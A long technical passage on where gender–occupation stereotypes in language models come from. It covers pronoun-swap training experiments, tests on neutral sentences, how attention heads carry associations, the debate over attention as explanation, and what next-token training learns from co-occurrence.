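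The swap narrowed but did not close the gap between the model's accuracy with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pronouns. Changing fewer than one token in a hundred, over a short stretch of training, was enough to weaken the stereotype. This result is the best evidence in either study that the pronouns around particular occupations matter, since most of the text, and most of its pronouns, stayed the same.

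The remaining gap is harder to interpret. The model had already trained on thousands of steps of unaltered text, and Nadkarni and colleagues did not remove what it had learned. They also matched pronouns to professions by document, so they swapped the pronouns of patients and relatives along with those of nurses, and missed documents that described nursing without naming the profession. Either the earlier training or the imprecise matching could leave some of the stereotype in place even if co-occurrence were its only source. The item sets are also small. With 18 items, one changed answer moves accuracy by almost six percentage points. The experiment took place early in training, so the effect on a finished model could be larger or smaller.

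The same paper reports a parallel experiment on facts. A model can learn that Paris is the capital of France from documents that contain both names. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced such documents just before the point where the model had originally learned each fact. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, the learning disappeared, but this meant replacing between 17% and 44% of the documents. Documents that mention only one of the two terms evidently contribute something, perhaps by connecting it to related terms. If gender associations work in the same way, text that mentions nurses without any pronoun could also contribute to the stereotype.

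### Preferences in sentences without gendered words

If co-occurrence with "he" and "she" fully explained a model's preference for one pronoun, the model should have no strong preference in a sentence whose words are not associated more with one pronoun than the other. Belem and colleagues tested this on 28 models. They calculated δ from the Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia, using windows of ten words and leaving out very common words such as "the". They then scored each sentence by its most skewed word and kept only the sentences that scored below a chosen limit.

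To create most of the sentences, the researchers picked 500 words with a δ close to zero and had ChatGPT write short sentences that contained one of them and a pronoun. They made a second version of each sentence with the other pronoun, and discarded pairs in which either version was unnatural. They also filtered WinoBias and Winogender in the same way. At the stricter of the two main limits, only 409 of the 1,586 WinoBias sentences were left, because most contain a word that leans clearly towards one pronoun.

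A model counted as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the pairs. For example, 22 of the 28 models preferred "We appreciate that he's here" to the version with "she". AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that most models preferred "she" in "[pronoun] plans adventurous vacations every year". Six computer scientists reviewed samples of the new sentences and considered about 97% of them neutral.

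Removing the skewed words made little difference. On the shortest of the new sentences, the share of neutral pairs changed by at most 1.33 percentage points between the full set and the strictest filter. On WinoBias, the share rose by at most 6.23 points and fell for some models. Neither larger models nor versions of Pythia trained on text without duplicates were consistently more neutral. Belem and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the sentences that could explain the preferences, and concluded that the behaviour may not be a simple effect of the training data.

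That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because δ leaves out the overall frequency of the pronouns. When every word in a sentence has a δ of zero, "he" is still more likely than "she" in the training text, by the ratio of their overall frequencies. Where that ratio is three to one, as in Wikipedia and WebText, a model that had learned only the ratio would exceed the limit of 1.65 on every pair, and the study would classify it as biased. That classification would be correct in one sense, but the cause would simply be that "he" is more common in the data.

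The masculine default fits the results on the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences, where the larger models all preferred "he" and pairs leaning male outnumbered pairs leaning female by more than 40 percentage points. It does not fit the results on the new sentences. On the shortest of these, the largest Pythia model leaned female by 21 points, though it leaned male by 55 points on WinoBias. OLMo also leaned female, while the OPT models from Meta leaned male.

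The position of the pronoun may be part of the reason. In the new sentences, the pronoun is typically at or near the beginning, so the model has almost no context when it predicts the pronoun, and most of the score comes from how probable the remaining words are after it. A difference in the probability of "He" and "She" at the start of a sentence could therefore affect nearly all of the new pairs. In WinoBias, the pronoun typically comes after nine other words, including both occupations. The study does not separate the pronoun's contribution to the score from that of the remaining words, so this is only a possible explanation.

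The filter also allows more skew than it appears to. If the logarithms are natural, a word at the limit of 0.65 shifts the odds between the pronouns by a factor of 1.9. And because the filter tests only the most skewed word, it misses small effects that add up. Four words with a δ of 0.3 each would all pass, but together they would multiply the odds by 3.3 if their effects were independent. The neutrality score is also coarse, since it doesn't change when a preference shrinks from 10:1 to 2:1.

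### What simple counts leave out

Belem and colleagues could calculate δ for only 46% of the English words in their vocabulary, because the others never appeared near both pronouns. Sentences such as "Brad is known for [pronoun] creativity" passed a strict version of the filter, and only the separate check for unnatural sentences removed them. The Pile contains some Spanish, in which "he" is a form of the verb "to have", so a few of the male co-occurrences have nothing to do with gender.

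The choice of gendered words also changes the results. When Belem and colleagues replaced "she" and "he" with "her" and "him", the ranking of words was similar. When they used "wife" and "husband", the ranking was negatively correlated with those from several other pairs. This may be because "wife" often appears in text about a man, as in "the engineer and his wife". Thaler and colleagues include family terms in their counts, so "the nurse and her husband" adds one female term and one male term, although the only person with a stated occupation is a woman.

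A count also loses information because it treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. "She wanted to be an engineer", "She was an engineer" and "She was never an engineer" all add the same amount to the count for "she" and "engineer". Words that are neutral separately may also be gendered in combination, which scores for individual words cannot detect. A transformer receives the words in order and can learn from their combinations, so its predictions can depend on patterns in the training text that are absent from a table of word pairs. Such patterns could explain preferences that remain after a filter on single words, without a source outside the data.

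## How attention carries an occupation's association to a pronoun

In "The nurse said that", attention heads have to carry the association from "nurse" to "that", where GPT-2 predicts the pronoun. The query–key part of each head determines which earlier positions it reads from, and the value–output part determines what it adds to the residual stream. A single head can carry the stereotype directly only if it reads from "nurse" and what it copies from there favours "she".

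### The query–key and value–output circuits

Elhage and colleagues call the two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit. In the QK circuit, the head multiplies the residual stream at "that" by one learned matrix, W_Q, and the residual stream at "nurse" by another, W_K. The dot product of the results gives the attention score:

score(that, nurse) = (W_Q x_that) · (W_K x_nurse) / √d

Here x is the residual stream vector at each word. The softmax then turns the scores for all the words into weights.

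In the OV circuit, the head multiplies the vector at "nurse" by W_V to get the value, and then by W_O, which converts the value into a vector that fits the residual stream. The model's output matrix contains one vector for "she" and one for "he", u_she and u_he, which it uses to compute their logits. The direct effect of "nurse" on the log-odds through this head is therefore:

effect = weight × [(u_she − u_he) · (W_O W_V x_nurse)]

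The part in square brackets is how much the log-odds would change if the head gave "nurse" all of its weight. We can call this the push of "nurse" towards "she". The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation and anything later layers do with the head's output.

The weight is never negative and doesn't depend on which pronoun comes next. A head that reads from the subject of the sentence might give the same weight to "nurse", "engineer" and "man". In that case, the three predictions would differ only because of the push.

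Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment that separates the two circuits. They run the model once and record every attention weight, then run it again with those weights fixed. In their simplified models, which have no feed-forward layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Changing a token then affects the output only through what the heads copy.

### Skip-trigrams

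The smallest model in which attention could produce the stereotype has a single layer of heads and no feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues trained models of this kind and found that each head can be read as a table of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram is a pattern of three tokens, "A … B C", in which A appears earlier in the text, B is the current token and C is the next one. "nurse … that she" would be an example, though it isn't one from their paper. The QK circuit would give "nurse" a high score when the current token is "that", and the OV circuit would raise the logit of "she" when the head attends to "nurse".

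With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries and found that most heads mainly copy, meaning that reading from a token makes the same token or a similar one more likely to come next. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads did this.

A head stores a skip-trigram "A … B C" in two pieces, one linking A to B and one linking A to C, so it can't treat each combination of three tokens separately. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

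The same limitation would affect pronouns. In "The nurse's brother said that", the speaker is the brother, but a one-layer head that reads from "nurse" would still push the prediction towards "she", because the association it carries is based on co-occurrence, not co-reference. Any attention weight on "brother" would leave less for "nurse" and push towards "he", so the prediction would depend on the balance between the two effects.

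Models with more layers can do better, because earlier heads change the vectors that later heads read. An earlier head could add information to "brother" that marks it as the subject, and this could affect where a later head attends. An earlier head could also copy "male" to the position of "nurse" in "the male nurse", which would change the push towards a pronoun. In models slightly larger than those they analysed, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict the right pronouns and verb forms.

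A head like this helps predict the pronoun after "The woman said that". If the vector for "nurse" shares features with the vector for "woman", as it does in older word embeddings, the same head would copy those features too. A stereotype could therefore influence the predicted pronoun without any head that specialises in occupations.

There is some direct evidence for fixed "he" and "she" directions in GPT-2. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits the matrices of each attention head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small into separate directions. Some directions raise the logit of "he" and others raise the logit of "she", and the context determines how strongly the model activates them. Changing the strength of activation flipped the predicted pronoun every time. With about 97% of the directions masked, the model's accuracy on the pronoun task fell only from 77% to 75%. The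 task tests whether a pronoun fits the person it refers to, so these results don't show that occupations use the same directions.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that one head matters for the pronoun after "The nurse said that", and that its scores at "that" are 0 for "The", 3 for "nurse", 1 for "said" and 1 for "that". The weight on "nurse" is:

e³ / (e⁰ + e³ + e¹ + e¹) = 20.1 / 26.5 ≈ 0.76

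Suppose also that "nurse" has a push of 2.0 towards "she", that the other three words have no push, and that the log-odds without this head are −0.5, which mildly favours "he". This makes the log-odds −0.5 + 0.76 × 2.0, or about 1.01. If "she" and "he" are the only options, the probability of "she" is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.01)), or about 73%.

The table shows what happens when the attention changes:

| | Weight on "nurse" | Log-odds | P(she) |
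|---|---|---|---|
| Without the head | – | −0.50 | 38% |
| One head, original scores | 0.76 | 1.01 | 73% |
| Score of "nurse" raised to 5 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 80% |
| All weight on "nurse" | 1.00 | 1.50 | 82% |
| Two identical heads, original scores | 0.76 each | 2.53 | 93% |

Raising the score for "nurse" from 3 to 5 multiplies its exponential by more than seven, but "nurse" already had three quarters of the weight, so the probability of "she" rises by only seven percentage points. Even with all of the weight on "nurse", the head can't raise the probability above 82%. Within one head, the weight sets how much of the occupation's association reaches the pronoun, from none to all of it.

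The push has no such limit. Doubling it to 4.0 at the original weight gives 93%, the same as adding a second head. The size of the push depends on the value and output matrices and on the vector at "nurse", which already contains the word's embedding and the output of any earlier layers. Most of the stereotype in this example was therefore already in that vector before the head read it.

The ceiling exists because a head's attention weights add up to one, so its direct effect on the pronoun log-odds can't exceed the largest push among the words it reads. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on another type of language model, uses the same fact to show that a head's mixture of values can't be longer than the weighted average of their lengths.

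Several heads together can exceed it, because each has its own weights. Vaswani and colleagues described a layer as joining its heads' outputs and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results.

The effects of real heads also nearly add up. Vig and colleagues took prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and replaced the attention weights of GPT-2's heads with those from the same prompt ending in "he". The effects of changing each head separately summed to within about 11% of the effect of changing them all together. But most heads had little effect, and many had effects in the opposite direction to the total, so a model with more heads doesn't necessarily have a stronger stereotype.

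### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights are easy to display as a coloured map over a sentence, and researchers have often treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*, using networks that classify texts or answer questions. Most were recurrent networks, an older type that processes words in order, with a single attention layer on top.

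In one example, a network correctly classified a film review as negative and gave the word "waste" a large attention weight. Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights that emphasized "was" and produced the same prediction with the rest of the network unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also compared the attention weights with the effect of deleting each word. On a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. There were exceptions, such as a network detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where changing the attention weights did affect positive predictions, perhaps because a few words in the notes were decisive.

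Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so a second set of weights doesn't discredit the first.

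They checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On a set of news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is unsurprising that changing the weights made little difference there. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

In another test, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored 0.700 with weights from a network trained to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. On one of the four tasks, however, the imitating network's weights did just as well.

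Neither paper tested a transformer language model, but one reason for Jain and Wallace's results applies to transformers too. In a recurrent network, the vector at each word also contains information from the surrounding words. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network whose vectors each came from one word, the attention weights agreed much better with their measures of importance. After a transformer's first layer, each word's vector can also contain information from other words. An early head could copy information about "nurse" to "said", and a later head could read it from there. A map of the later head's weights would then highlight "said" instead of "nurse". Vig and colleagues found an influential head in GPT-2 that attended to the words after the stereotypical occupation instead of the occupation itself.

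### Large weights with small effects

Even when a head reads directly from a word, the attention weight only partly determines what that word adds to the head's output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length (norm) of the vector each word adds. This length equals the attention weight multiplied by the length of the word's transformed value. They applied the measure to BERT, a masked language model that places a special marker after each passage of text. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads give this marker very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions.

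Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's transformed vectors are short, so it adds little to the output. Heads that gave it more weight tended to have shorter vectors for it (a rank correlation of −0.69). BERT also had shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones, while the attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

Newer models have a similar pattern at the start of the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models, even though it usually carries little information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues found that in five open models the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an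 ordinary token's in the same head. A head with nothing useful to copy can therefore put most of its weight on the first token and copy little.

Large weights on sinks sometimes affect the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines sinks within the image input of models that process both images and text. In one group of models, these sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. In some layers of another model, Gemma 4, the sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing them considerably changed the output's direction.

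Length is also an incomplete measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply the attention weight by the length of the word's transformed value relative to the output, and by the cosine of the angle between that value and the output. The result is negative when the value points away from the output. To test the measure, they removed the values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens in four language models and recorded how much the models' predictions got worse. Their measure identified the important tokens best, and the attention weight alone did worst.

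Even this measure is too general for studying the stereotype, because "nurse" could supply most of a head's output without affecting the choice between "she" and "he". The relevant part of the output lies along the difference between the two pronouns' output vectors, as in the formula for the push.

That part can also have the opposite sign from what the weights suggest. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes an experiment in which a false statement in the prompt competes with a fact the model has learned. The researchers converted each head's output into its effect on the logits. Two heads supplied about 70% of the total effect against the false answer. They attended to that answer's position and lowered its logit. Similarly, a head could attend strongly to "nurse" and make "she" less likely.

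### From attention weights to causes

Attention weights are still useful for choosing which heads to test. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied models that translate sentences about occupations into languages with grammatical gender. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attended to "he" or "she" in the English sentence, then switched off the highest-ranked ones.

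In one model translating into Italian, switching off 4 of the 1,024 heads changed the preferred article from feminine to masculine in 74.3% of sentences with a feminine pronoun, but from masculine to feminine in only 9.5% of sentences with a masculine pronoun. Switching off random heads had almost no effect. The heads that attended to "she" were therefore important, but attention to "he" was mostly unnecessary, perhaps because the model chooses the masculine form by default.

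Switching off a head shows that the model depends on it, but not what the head copies. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives an example from arithmetic with clock times. Switching off a small group of heads damaged the answers, and restoring the original output of the leading head repaired 82% of the damage from switching that head off. Yet the head seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than whether to add or subtract, because moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt had no greater effect than moving it from another subtraction prompt. A head that GPT-2 needs to predict "she" after "nurse" could likewise carry general information about the sentence, while another component supplies the stereotype.

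### When attention could strengthen a stereotype

A model amplifies an association when the association is stronger in its output than in a stated baseline. In the invented corpus from the previous section, the log-odds of "she" over "he" in sentences with "nurse" were 0.69. The single head in the worked example produces 1.01, so a model with this head would amplify the association relative to that corpus.

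The effect is the product of the attention weight and the push, so the output alone can't show which of them is too large. Reducing the weight from 0.76 to 0.60 would bring the log-odds down to 0.69, but so would reducing the push from 2.0 to 1.57.

The attention weights themselves are responsible only if changing them while keeping the values fixed changes the strength of the association.

A head could raise the log-odds of "she" more after some occupations than others just by giving those occupations more attention weight. Suppose it adds 2.0 times the attention weight to the log-odds for any occupation, and gives "nurse" a weight of 0.76 and "engineer" a weight of 0.25. The log-odds would then be about 1.0 higher after "nurse".

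Attention weights can change the probability more when there is an attention sink. If "The", the first token in "The nurse said that", had a score of 5 instead of 0, the weight on "nurse" would be only 0.12 and the probability of "she" about 43%. Raising the score of "nurse" from 3 to 5 would then increase the probability to 62%, a much larger change than in the original example. The probability still could not exceed 82%.

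Attention to the occupation could also reduce attention to better evidence. In "The nurse adjusted his tie and said that", suppose "nurse" has a push of +2.0 and "his" a push of −4.0, with the same default as before. If a head divides its weight equally between them, the probability of "she" is about 18%. If it gives "nurse" 80% and "his" 20%, the probability rises to about 57%, even though the values are the same.

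Finally, several heads could each carry the association, and their total could exceed the baseline. Whether this counts as an effect of attention depends on how that effect is defined, because each head's contribution still comes from its value–output circuit. The excess would also remain only if other heads and the feed-forward layers did not cancel it, and training tends to correct predictions that are too confident on average.

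One could test whether the attention weights contribute to the excess by recording them for a neutral prompt, such as "The person said that", and substituting them for the attention weights the model computes on "The nurse said that". If the log-odds moved towards the baseline, the difference in weights would be part of the cause. If they stayed the same, the excess would have to come from what the heads copy or from the other components.

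In their attention experiment, Vig and colleagues changed only the attention weights. The pronoun was already in the prompt, so the experiment measured how the model interprets "she", not how likely the model is to write it. For prompts such as "The nurse said that", they instead changed neuron activations at the occupation word, which alters what later heads copy from that word and can also alter how much attention they give it.

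## What next-token training learns from co-occurrence

An attention head's effect on the pronoun depends on its attention weights and on how much the words it reads shift the prediction toward "she" or "he". Training sets both. To see what training does to a stereotype, we can consider a hypothetical context that appears many times in the training text, followed by "she" in 80% of cases and "he" in the other 20%.

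### Why the best prediction is 80%

Training scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, its average loss in this context is:

L(q) = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The slope of this function is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.8. The loss rises on both sides of that point:

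| P(she) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.526 |
| 80% | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.545 |
| 99% | 0.929 |
| 100% | infinite |

If "she" is correct in four cases out of five, a model that exaggerated the pattern by giving "she" a probability of 99% would have almost twice the minimum loss, because it would give "he" a probability of only 1% in the cases where "he" is correct.

If 80% of the pronouns in a given context are "she" and the rest are "he", training moves q, the model's probability of "she", toward 0.8. Each "she" in the text raises the log-odds of "she" in proportion to 1 − q, and each "he" lowers them in proportion to q. At q = 0.9, the average upward step is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the average downward step is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so q falls. At q = 0.8, both are 0.16, so the updates balance.

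*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general form of this result. The average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data and is zero only when they match exactly. The constant, 0.500 in this example, is the lowest average loss any model can reach, since the context doesn't determine the pronoun. A real model also assigns some probability to other words, but the result applies to every token, so the ratio of "she" to "he" is still four to one.

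At its optimum, then, next-token training reproduces the association in the training text at its original strength. This holds under several conditions:

- The text contains enough examples of the context for the frequencies to be reliable.
- The model has enough capacity to make a separate prediction for this context.
- Training continues until the loss reaches its minimum.
- The prompts at test time come from the same distribution as the training text.

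The result also applies only to the model's probabilities, and the way a program picks words from them can add exaggeration.

### Conditions that real training doesn't meet

Most contexts longer than a few words appear once in the training text or not at all. Suppose "she" would follow a certain context 80% of the time in an unlimited supply of text, but the training text contains that context only five times. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five examples continue with "she". If they do, the loss on them is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 100%. A model that memorised these examples would match its training text perfectly but overestimate how often "she" follows that context in new text.

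Models usually avoid this by using what a context shares with similar ones. But then the prediction for a rare context depends on how well the model generalises, and the argument about the minimum no longer guarantees that the prediction is correct.

The test prompts are unusual too, because few documents begin with "The nurse said that". In ordinary text, those words usually follow other sentences, which may already have given the nurse's name or pronoun. When the prompt contains nothing else, the model has to extrapolate.

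Some evidence suggests that base models come close to the optimum anyway. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares models' confidence in their answers to questions with how often the answers are right. When base models answered immediately, they were well calibrated in nearly all of the experiments, meaning that answers with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Further training after the next-token stage could break the calibration.

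These questions were not about pronouns. Calibration is also an average over many prompts, so a model could be overconfident about nurses and underconfident about librarians and still look well calibrated.

### How attention changes during training

The loss determines which probabilities the model should learn, but different sets of weights can produce the same probabilities. Researchers have developed theories of training dynamics to try to predict which words attention will favour during training. This work mostly uses very small models.

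In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed a transformer with one layer and one attention head. At the start of training, the last token (the query) attends equally to all earlier tokens. The researchers divided these into distinct tokens, which appear before only one possible next token, and common tokens, such as "the", which appear before several. They proved that attention to distinct tokens grows and that, if there is only one common token, attention to it shrinks. With several common tokens, the second result requires further conditions. Among the distinct tokens, the one that most often co-occurs with the query comes to receive more attention than the others. The paper calls this the "scan". In the later "snap", growth becomes so slow that the weights look frozen before one token has taken all the attention.

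By the strict definition, "nurse" is a common token because it appears before both "she" and "he", so it doesn't follow that attention will settle on "nurse" and ignore "the". Tian and colleagues remark that a token can look distinct in a small dataset but turn out to be common in a larger one. If a small corpus happened to contain only female nurses, attention could move to "nurse" more strongly than a larger corpus would justify.

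The proofs assume that the model has no information about word order, that the sequences are very long, that each next token always follows the same query token, and that the output part of the model learns much faster than attention. They also assume that the context determines the next token, so the ideal prediction always gives that token a probability of 100%. The theory therefore doesn't cover a pronoun split 80/20, or whether attention would push the more common pronoun's probability above 80%. In experiments on Wikipedia text, first-layer attention did become concentrated and then stop changing, in both one-layer and three-layer models. In a small experiment on artificial data with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, which tokens attention favoured depended on the learning rate.

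Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe a stricter kind of selection in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*. They also used a single attention layer, but trained only the query–key weights. For each last token, they drew a graph of the training data, with an arrow from each next token to every token in the text before it. If arrows lead from one token to another but not back, the first has priority, and training drives the attention weight of the second towards zero whenever both are present (hard retrieval). If arrows lead both ways, the two tokens share the attention (soft composition).

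Uncertain pronouns fall under soft composition. Suppose that the text before "that" contains one "she" and one "he", and that the next word is "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20%. The arrows between the pronouns then point both ways. In this model, the loss depends on the correct token's attention weight just as it depended on q above, so if no other word competes, the best weights are 80% on "she" and 20% on "he". Even with hard retrieval, the model reproduces the frequencies. However, the theory applies only when the next token already appears in the text, so it covers copying an earlier pronoun but not producing the first "she" after "The nurse said that".

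*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer model trained to detect whether two chosen words appeared in the same text. A simplified feed-forward layer learned first, and the model classified every training example correctly before attention had noticeably changed. Attention and the feed-forward layer then developed together, as the two words attended more to each other and the model became more confident. This growing confidence was appropriate because the text always determined the answer. If the answer were "yes" only 80% of the time, the loss would start to rise once the model's confidence in "yes" passed 80%.

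In these three studies, training moves attention towards informative words or leaves it unchanged at first. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that attention can temporarily focus on frequent tokens instead. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. The embeddings and output weights first align along a single direction, determined by how frequent each token is overall, while attention barely changes. At this point, the model predicts each token with a probability equal to its overall frequency, whatever the current token is. Attention then focuses on the most frequent token. Later, the embeddings of the rarer tokens change and this focus weakens (dilution), which allows the model to start telling the rarer tokens apart. The cycle then repeats with the next most frequent token.

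The same simplified model went through similar stages on Wikipedia text and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Attention first favoured tokens such as "the", "a" and spaces, then moved away from them. In Tian and colleagues' analysis, attention moves away from common tokens from the beginning, probably because they assume that the output part of the model has already learned useful predictions. In *Focus and Dilution*, by contrast, all the parameters start close to zero and learn together.

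A model that predicts overall frequencies would prefer "he" after every occupation, since "he" is more common than "she" in most corpora. The masculine default should therefore appear earlier in training than differences in the pronouns the model predicts for nurses and engineers. None of these studies measured pronouns, but researchers could test this prediction on models with public checkpoints.

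### Co-occurrence in the first weights

More recently, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived approximate formulas that connect the weights early in training directly to word counts. Their model can have several attention layers but has no feed-forward layers. After s updates with a learning rate of η, the output matrix has grown roughly in proportion to sη, the value matrices to (sη)², and the query–key matrices to (sη)⁴. If sη is 0.02, these factors are 0.02, 0.0004 and 0.00000016.

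The output matrix first learns which tokens directly follow each other. The value matrices combine this with a co-occurrence statistic, which measures how often each token appears anywhere in the text before a given next token. The query–key matrices are still so small that each position attends almost equally to everything before it. "Nurse" can therefore begin to affect the prediction of a later pronoun before the model has learned to attend to "nurse" more than to other tokens.

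When attention starts to change, it moves towards tokens whose values already help to predict the next one. If "nurse" already makes "she" more likely and this improves predictions, training increases the attention weight on "nurse", which strengthens the effect. Attention could plausibly reinforce an association this way, but only while doing so lowers the loss. If the pronoun is "she" in 80% of cases and "he" in 20%, the loss is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 80%.

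The formulas also imply that early associations are blurred, because each one spreads to other words that tend to follow the same tokens. Im and colleagues found this kind of overlap in TinyStories between "they" and both "she" and "he". Since "she" and "he" also follow many of the same words, "nurse" would initially raise the scores of both, and the model would need further training to separate them. Until then, the model would be more likely to understate the difference between occupations than to exaggerate it.

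In a three-layer model trained slowly on TinyStories, the real weights matched the formulas almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. With a higher learning rate, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data. In a larger model, a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, the match was close early in training and then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Simple co-occurrence seems to describe well what a language model learns first, but it doesn't fully describe the finished model.

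### Feed-forward layers and gradient noise

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, argue that a transformer learns simple associations, such as which token tends to follow which, mainly in its feed-forward layers, while attention learns to use the particular text in the prompt.

In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences containing a trigger character. Half of the time, the next character was a target that differed from one sequence to the next, and otherwise it was a noise token that was the same in all sequences. The model could predict the noise token just by learning that it often follows the trigger, but to predict the target, it had to find an earlier trigger in the sequence and copy what came after it.

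The trained model gave the noise token a probability close to 50%, its frequency in the training data, as the loss calculation predicts. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti removed the second feed-forward layer, the probability of the correct target rose to about 98%. That layer had stored the link between the trigger and the noise token, while the second attention layer had learned to read the target and skip the noise. The model learned to predict the noise token within the first few steps of training and to copy the target later.

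They attribute the order to noise in the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update to the model's parameters. Training estimates the gradient from a sample of examples, so the estimate contains random error. At the trigger's position, the feed-forward layer receives the same input in every example, so the updates linking that input to the noise token add up. Attention initially averages over the whole sequence, which contains different characters each time. In their simplified one-layer model, this weakens attention's signal by a factor equal to the number of ordinary tokens in the vocabulary. The feed-forward layer can therefore learn the link from relatively few examples, while attention needs more examples as the vocabulary grows.

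To look for the same division in language models, they replaced feed-forward matrices with approximations that kept only the strongest components. In a one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the prompt "Madrid is located in" originally gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. With the approximations, "the" fell to 2.7% and "Spain" rose to 30.0%. They also tested 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The approximations raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. During training, Pythia learned to predict "the" after about 10 steps but began to prefer the correct name only after about 2,000.

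The removed components have some use. On a set of school mathematics problems, removing them slightly lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 model, from 82.7% to 82.3%, when the prompt contained the standard eight worked examples. With only one example, removing them raised accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1%.

The occupation stereotype is a simple association, but it does not fit the feed-forward side of this division, because Chen, Bruna and Bietti define a distributional association as one that depends only on the last token. In "The nurse said that", the last token is "that". A general tendency for "he" to follow "that" fits their definition, but the effect of having "nurse" rather than "engineer" comes from an earlier word. The closest match in their experiments is "Madrid is located in", where an earlier word also makes an associated word more likely. They count this example as reasoning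 but acknowledge that it could be seen as retrieving an association. Weakening the feed-forward layers made "Spain" more likely, so the same treatment might not weaken the link between "nurse" and "she".

They also suggest extending the definition to everything in the residual stream at the last token. By then, attention may have copied information about the nurse to "that", and a feed-forward layer could supply the stereotype by using this information to raise the score of "she".

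Simple associations don't have to be in feed-forward layers either. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a model without feed-forward layers, the value matrix of the attention layer stored the noise association as well. Im and colleagues found that early in Pythia's training, the associations between tokens were similar with or without the output of the feed-forward layers, except in the first layer.

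### Counting the same evidence twice

Amplification can also arise when a model combines several clues. Suppose that "she" and "he" are equally common overall, and that a sentence contains two clues, "nurse" and "maternity". Each on its own makes "she" four times as likely as "he". If the model adds the log-odds, it gets:

log 4 + log 4 = log 16

The odds are now 16:1, so the probability of "she" is 94%. This is correct if the clues are independent, so that even among nurses, "maternity" appears four times as often with "she" as with "he". But if "maternity" doesn't help predict the pronoun once we know that the person is a nurse, the correct odds are still 4:1, and the model has counted the same evidence twice.

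Training prevents this if the two clues always appear together. Their pushes towards "she" grow until the total reaches log 4 (about 1.39), then stop. If they start equal and receive the same updates, each ends at about 0.69, which corresponds to odds of only 2:1.

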